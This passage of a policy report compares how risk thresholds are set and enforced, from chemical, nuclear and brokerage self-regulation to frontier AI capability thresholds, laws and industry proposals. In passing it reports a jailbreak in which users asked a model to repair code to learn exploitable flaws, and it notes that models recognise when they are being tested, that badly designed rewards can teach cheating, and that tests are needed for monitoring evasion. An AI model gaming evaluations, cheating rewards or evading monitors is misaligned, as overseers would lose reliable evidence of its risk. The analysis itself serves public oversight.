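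From 1990 to 1996, members improved on this measure more slowly than other companies. The difference was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a company's yearly progress, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, though that test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox call the evidence of slower progress weak. Their finding of no sign that membership helped is better supported.

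The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had nothing to do with the programme. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Joining may have protected companies from public pressure, which then fell on non-members. Or members may have reported their emissions more carefully to begin with, and so looked dirtier than they were.

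A later study found a worse result. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant's pollution was falling by 4% a year.

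The same economists found that the programme also prevented accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). Using one method, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Using another, they estimated 0.66 per 100. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. The results probably differ from those for pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its emissions mostly harm other people. Companies may police themselves reasonably well against losses they would bear anyway.

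King and Lenox suggested that informed outsiders with real sanctions could make such a programme work. The industry soon introduced some outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, speaking for the association, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, members needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An auditor can confirm that a company's management system includes a target and a plan without asking whether the target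 is strict enough.

### Nuclear operators under the NRC

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They faced the chemical industry's problem more acutely, since one more bad accident might have closed every plant in the country. The companies pay for INPO, which sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the chief executives. The companies' shared insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

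The NRC sets the legal limits on how much radiation and accident risk the public must tolerate, and INPO pushes operators to do better than those limits require. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

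INPO had privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and senior executives left. Peer pressure became much more effective once the company had lost permission to run the plant.

Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year at each reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Having two inspectors also didn't guarantee that either would notice a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, after both INPO and the NRC had missed years of warning signs. INPO's secrecy encourages operators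 to be frank, but prevents the public from checking how well its inspections work.

INPO had advantages that are rare in other industries. It had few members, and regulation limited competition among them, so members lost little by helping each other.

### Brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people want to copy for AI, has far more members and formal powers. It took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor registered under a 1938 law that let brokers regulate themselves, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

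The firms pay for FINRA through fees on their income, trades and staff. It also keeps the fines it collects, usually tens of millions of dollars a year, and receives no tax money. To limit the industry's influence, its board has more members from outside the industry than from inside.

FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders with fines, suspensions or expulsion. Some of its rules set safety thresholds. For example, an investor who borrows to buy shares must generally keep a stake of at least 25% of the shares' value, so someone holding $10,000 of shares can owe the broker no more than $7,500. The SEC must approve most new rules and can change existing ones. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

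Its record is mixed. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who had coordinated their prices at customers' expense. The organisation had to spend $100 million on better enforcement and give outsiders more control. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had missed several warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. The SEC had missed warnings about Stanford too, so direct public regulation might have done no better. FINRA publishes financial advisers' records, which allowed the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru to find that about 7% of advisers had a history of misconduct and that a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA had allowed many of these advisers to keep working.

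Courts have recently questioned how much FINRA may do before the SEC reviews its decisions. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine Securities expelled for taking customers' money through unreasonable fees. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and opened a fast-track case that could have expelled it before any SEC review. Expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold that power alone. The court did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

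Failures are easier to detect in brokerage than in work with a poorly measured hazard. Customers who lose money usually find out and complain, so FINRA and the SEC can learn from failures within a few years, whereas a worker with a slow-growing cancer may never discover what caused it.

### Who chooses, who can refuse and who revises

| | Who sets the tolerable risk | Who can say no | How the number changes |
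|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes (SSHAC) | NRC, using an engineering society's target | NRC | Staff update the hazard estimate and keep the target |
| Dutch carcinogens | Government | Minister | Review, normally every four years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists at first, then NIH | NIH, for laboratories it funds | NIH amends its guidelines |
| Responsible Care | Each company | Nobody, in practice | Each company resets its own target |
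| INPO | NRC, with INPO aiming higher | NRC | NRC changes its rules, INPO its standards |
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA, the SEC and the courts | FINRA proposes a change to the SEC |

Who drafts the threshold seems to matter less than whether someone else can reject it and impose a penalty. Like the chemical companies, the scientists at Asilomar wrote their own rules, but NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding. The NRC can close a plant, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. These cases are few and differ in many other ways, so they cannot prove that the power to reject made the difference. The Dutch silica limit also shows that an authority may have that power and not use it.

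Separating the estimate from the choice of tolerable risk makes revision easier, but it requires experts who can express the danger as a number. Seismologists can estimate how often the ground will shake, and toxicologists can estimate deaths at a given exposure, however roughly. The biologists of 1975 couldn't quantify their hazard, so they set a measurable standard for the barrier instead. That approach suits a new hazard better, as long as somebody independent tests the barrier and the rules can be tightened as easily as relaxed.

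## Who sets the capability thresholds for frontier AI now, and what do they measure?

The companies that build frontier AI write their own capability thresholds, choose the tests and judge whether a model has crossed them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make parts of this arrangement compulsory. The laws themselves set few numbers, and the main one is the amount of computing a developer used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do.

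### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, without assessing how dangerous the model might be.

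A capability threshold depends on what the trained model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a known biological weapon, so someone has to test the model and interpret the result.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. Examples include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earthquake target of about 1 in 100,000 a year and the Dutch target for workplace carcinogens. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident, but gives no probability.

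In principle, a public authority could choose the tolerable level of risk, modellers could work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and a compute figure could be used to identify the models worth testing. Most companies have instead started with capabilities, without stating the level of risk that is tolerable.

### The same weapon in three companies' words

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company could choose its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of 12 published safety frameworks. Nine of the 12 contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

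Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the basic idea as an if-then commitment, in which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a threshold for a model's ability to help people with modest skills or resources make biological weapons. The table uses the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared.

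| Company and date | Who receives the help | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | The model can "significantly help" them make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI ("High"), April 2025 | "novice" actors | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
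| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | The model's help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds depend on the help a model gives, while Google DeepMind's depends on the consequences of that help, and so also on how many people would attempt an attack and how many could get access to the model. If only a few vetted laboratories could use a model that taught novices very well, it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

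OpenAI measures the help a model gives against a 2021 baseline, before modern chatbots. If a company instead compared each new model with the previous one, it could find a small increase every time and never trigger its safeguards, even after the total help had become large.

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own wording. According to Anterola and colleagues, it acknowledged in April that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also conceded that, on a literal reading of its higher threshold, which covers helping expert teams make novel weapons, many existing models already gave significant help. Anthropic considered that reading a poor guide to the danger it had in mind, and in May it revised the higher threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

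The revision may well be an improvement. But when one company writes the threshold, tests the model and edits the wording, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a relaxation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version to take effect that year. Anthropic can correct its thresholds much faster than OSHA can correct a chemical limit, and no outside authority has to approve the changes.

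### A common floor for hacking

The companies' policies differ more on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI's ability to improve itself. It has two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has one. Anthropic has none; its 2025 policy postponed the decision, and its February 2026 version dropped the category.

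Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that evaluators use as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's policy required no safeguards for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, although the model completed the attack more often.

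Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 corporations so that they could prepare defences, as Fischer (2026) reported in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s New AI Model?*. The company chose this tight restriction using its own judgement at the time, and no cyber threshold committed it to do the same with its next model.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every company. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all within a budget of 100 million tokens. The standard has to specify the budget, because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

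The proposed rule would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run couldn't decide the result. The chosen interval doesn't prevent this, because a single success always puts its lower end above zero. With one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. Evaluators could also miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and evaluators would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

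Anterola and colleagues also tried to convert capability into expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

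These figures are rough because they scale with an estimate of current cybercrime that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. But it does show that a capability that is tolerable under restricted access can be intolerable under public release, so a threshold that ignores access covers only part of the danger.

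They could not produce a similar minimum for biology. The three companies' lower thresholds already resemble one another, but no single available test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and able to cover the whole path from an idea to an attack. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on speed instead, which a model crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

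### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can apply the label to a model below this threshold and can change the threshold. Developers of models with the label must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

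The Act contains no capability thresholds. Companies set them under a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, much as harmonised standards do for other products. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines its own measurable tiers of capability and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

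EU authorities therefore choose the hazards and the company proposes the level, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked that power to refuse. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little record to judge.

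California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The researchers hope that the evidence will support better rules later.

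California punishes a company for breaking its own framework but not for setting its thresholds too high, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic created, alongside its scaling policy, a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models it uses only internally.

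New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure, $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophe as California's law, and it also lets the company set the capability thresholds. It adds a state office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

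| | Compute threshold | Capability thresholds | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵, set by legislators and adjustable by the Commission | Company sets them for four named risks | Company proposes and justifies it, and the Commission can object |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, set by legislators | Company sets and publishes them | Law defines the harm but not the likelihood |
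| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, set by legislators | Company sets and publishes them | Law defines the harm but not the likelihood |
| White House accord | None | Company sets them | Company decides |

California may soon go further. In November its governor recommended giving the state power to order a model shut down in an emergency and to cap the computing a company uses to have AI do AI research, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap would be a safety threshold set by the state. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Australia also plans a regulator, which would face the same choice between setting thresholds itself and checking those that companies set.

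### Washington acts without a threshold

The US federal government has intervened more abruptly and without publishing a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut off its latest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department placed them under export controls. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

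The administration's stated reason for acting against Anthropic was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #173*, users could ask Fable to fix code and learn from the repair what weakness an attacker could exploit. Older models could find the same weaknesses. He argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model bad at programming.

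Even if officials were right to worry, Anthropic had no stated level it could test its model against beforehand, and its competitors could not tell whether their own models would be next. The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours. The government had the power to refuse, which the earlier cases suggest is important, but it had no published standard for using that power.

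An executive order the same month provided for classified benchmarking of frontier models. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot check a threshold that rests on classified results. The government also told its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing evaluations, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #172*.

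On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

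The accord names hazards, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but sets no threshold for any of them. National Law Review notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. An auditor could find every control working as designed even if the company's thresholds were far too lenient. Audits of Responsible Care had the same limitation.

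On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a first board review. These steps may produce better evidence about each company's practices, but they do not change the thresholds.

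### Why the danger is hard to measure

A threshold works only if evaluators can tell which side of it a model is on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, because the technology changes so quickly.

Tests soon become too easy. Leading models now score about 93% on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking problems, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR uses a more flexible measure, the "time horizon", which estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results no longer show where that 50% point lies, and the upper end of the estimate depends mostly on the curve that METR fits. This happened with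 Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's tasks could not measure reliably, according to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*. The title of a METR report describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

More realistic tests can measure higher levels of capability, but their results are noisier. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the company-funded Frontier Model Forum, describes trials in which novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without a model. The laboratory trial of 153 novices used this design, and only nine completed its core tasks.

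Anthropic's trials of help with biological weapons show that noise could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The company had decided in advance that a doubling of participants' scores would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold. Evaluators then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. Newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, which can change how they perform.

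Capability is also only a proxy for harm. Suppose an attack needs four steps, with success rates of 80%, 5%, 20% and 10%, so the chance of completing all four is 0.08%. A model that made the first step certain would raise that chance only to 0.1%, while a model that raised the second step from 5% to 20% would quadruple it to 0.32%. In biology, the first step is mostly planning, and models already do so well at it that the tests are no longer informative. The later steps depend on practical skill and materials, and few tests cover them.

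The bottleneck offers some reassurance, but perhaps not for long. Anterola and colleagues describe AI systems that plan gene-editing experiments and guide laboratory work in real time. An attacker with several ways around a difficult step is also more likely to get past it than a single chain of probabilities implies. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so no one can check an estimate for the whole chain against experience. The experts' forecasts of AI's virology skills were off by at least five years, which is another reason to be cautious about their estimates.

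Companies also hold most of the evidence. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up AI research. METR was free to publish its general conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in an account reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. ACGIH's critics similarly complained about company data that nobody outside the committee could read.

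### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Companies have often responded to this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as having crossed that threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now promises to keep certain protections at that level whatever its competitors do, including input and output filters, access limits, and security against theft.

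OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5, which it treated as High for biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It later began planning as though each new model could reach High for hacking, after its models' score on one type of hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded that November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the biological threshold.

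The rule-out approach reverses the burden of proof that the benzene ruling placed on the regulator. The company has to show that its model is safe enough, and uncertainty leads to more protection. This is a sensible default for a poorly measured hazard, and the companies adopted it without a law that specified it.

They have applied it less firmly to the higher thresholds. Anthropic described the evidence for ruling out its novel-weapons threshold as "less clear" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but did not treat either model as having crossed it. Anthropic thus decided how much doubt was acceptable, and with it how much risk other people should bear.

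In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model would reach Critical, its highest capability level, in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model Astra and described work to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI released a model from that line, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The threshold led to a public warning and extra work on safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough.

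Ruling out a capability becomes harder as models reach the top scores on tests. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below an upper bound. If no test can supply that bound, a company that follows this standard strictly must treat every new model as dangerous. It will then be under pressure to rewrite the threshold or accept weaker evidence.

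### A number that regulators can count

Legislators chose compute partly because it avoids these problems. A developer knows the figure early, an auditor can check it against records, and two people calculating it should get similar answers. The biologists of 1975 set their limit on bacterial survival for the same reason. But survival was closely connected to the harm they feared, whereas the connection between compute and danger is weakening.

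On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the 10²⁶ figure.

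A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under California's law. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it had trained even one model above that threshold, since its revenue is well over $500 million. But the duties tied to individual models, such as publishing a safety report at release, would not legally apply to its models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, though a less careful company with equally efficient methods could release a comparable model and publish nothing about it.

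Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also warned that a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He said the cutoff had already left a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a cutoff of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would match the EU's. McCandlish expects the lower cutoff to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

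David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use about 100 times as much compute, roughly 10²⁷. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure showed that some leading models use less than a tenth of that. The worry about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's can exempt them without exempting powerful models from rich companies.

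A lower figure would need revising too. If developers became three times as efficient each year, after about two years they could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵. As the hacking tests showed, compute used to answer questions after training also improves results, but it doesn't count towards the threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, "pretraining loss", which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on it, and not pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss takes account of efficient methods that a compute count misses. But it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through practice and feedback. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic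 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much that omits:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure. He also says that limiting the first stage of training could push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests on the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring. That would bring back the measurement problems that compute and loss were meant to avoid.

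A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results, provided that officials can update it as training methods change and add models that fall below it. The European Commission can do both. California's technology department must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend a new threshold, and 10²⁶ will remain in force until the legislature changes it.

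## Who should set AI capability thresholds?

Most of the leading proposals to stop AI companies from setting their own capability thresholds come from the companies themselves. In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed an outside authority, and by September their companies were planning an authority of their own. They all agree that a company should not set its thresholds alone, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release.

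### What the companies propose

The plan proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the government the most power. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outside evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei had previously backed laws that only required companies to disclose their precautions, because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He believes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has now shown that the dangers are real enough to justify binding rules.

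Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would assess its own models and engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of that assessment.

Neither text gives a level of capability or a probability of harm at which a release must stop. The framework refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", so someone has to decide what is significant. Under one option in the framework, the agency could act only if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review had found a significant risk, or if the process was faulty, such as when the evaluator was unqualified, regardless of the agency's own view of the risk. The evaluator would then in practice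 choose the tolerable risk, and the agency would enforce that choice. The FAA has far more freedom to reach its own conclusion about an aircraft.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would give the main role to a new standards body. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its money. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point.

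The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "frontier-class". Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would therefore decide which models to test and what counts as passing. Hassabis wants it to update the tests about every three months and eventually to write secret ones, so that companies cannot train their models for them. He does not say what the federal overseer could do if the body set the pass mark too low.

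OpenAI has made separate proposals for the United States and for the world. Its US proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. By September the company's position had changed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce a stop.

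OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a forum led by the United States to set global AI standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his July Financial Times article, which names aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency among its models. Governments, independent experts and others would agree on the standards, and the forum would make AI technology available to the countries and companies that followed them. Losing that access appears to be the only penalty for not following the standards.

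Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea at a lunch with G7 leaders in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the offer only if they and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. The larger obstacle is opposition from the United States, which is supposed to lead. At the United Nations in September, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator the next day (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). A forum that could govern the companies probably would not survive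 that opposition, though one that only sets standards might.

### A standards body without the government

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had been reported by early December.

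Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal backing. According to a Chinese summary of The Information's report (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the draft stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

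The Authority would decide which models need evaluation, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its planners have not settled whether it should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, which some of them think has too few resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that they also have not said how it would enforce anything. FINRA can expel a broker because the law requires brokers to join and the SEC backs FINRA. The Authority would copy FINRA's funding and rule-writing, but without a legal membership requirement or a regulator's backing. Lehane says that industry standards should complement federal rules, not replace them, but there are no federal rules yet.

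| Proposal | Who defines the threshold | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | Law sets the compute cutoff; the agency or the evaluators judge what risk is too high | Approved private evaluators or a government agency | The agency, perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Law and CAISI decide which models need evaluation | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Nobody but the developer |
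| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Altman's forum | The forum | Not specified | Nobody directly |
| Standards Authority | The Authority | Undecided | Not specified |

The federal government already reviews some models before release. Officials may have access for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but participation is voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish the procedure. Altman confirmed that OpenAI submitted its Astra model. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore mainly change who writes the tests, since it would give outsiders little more access than the government already has.

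### What experts outside the companies want

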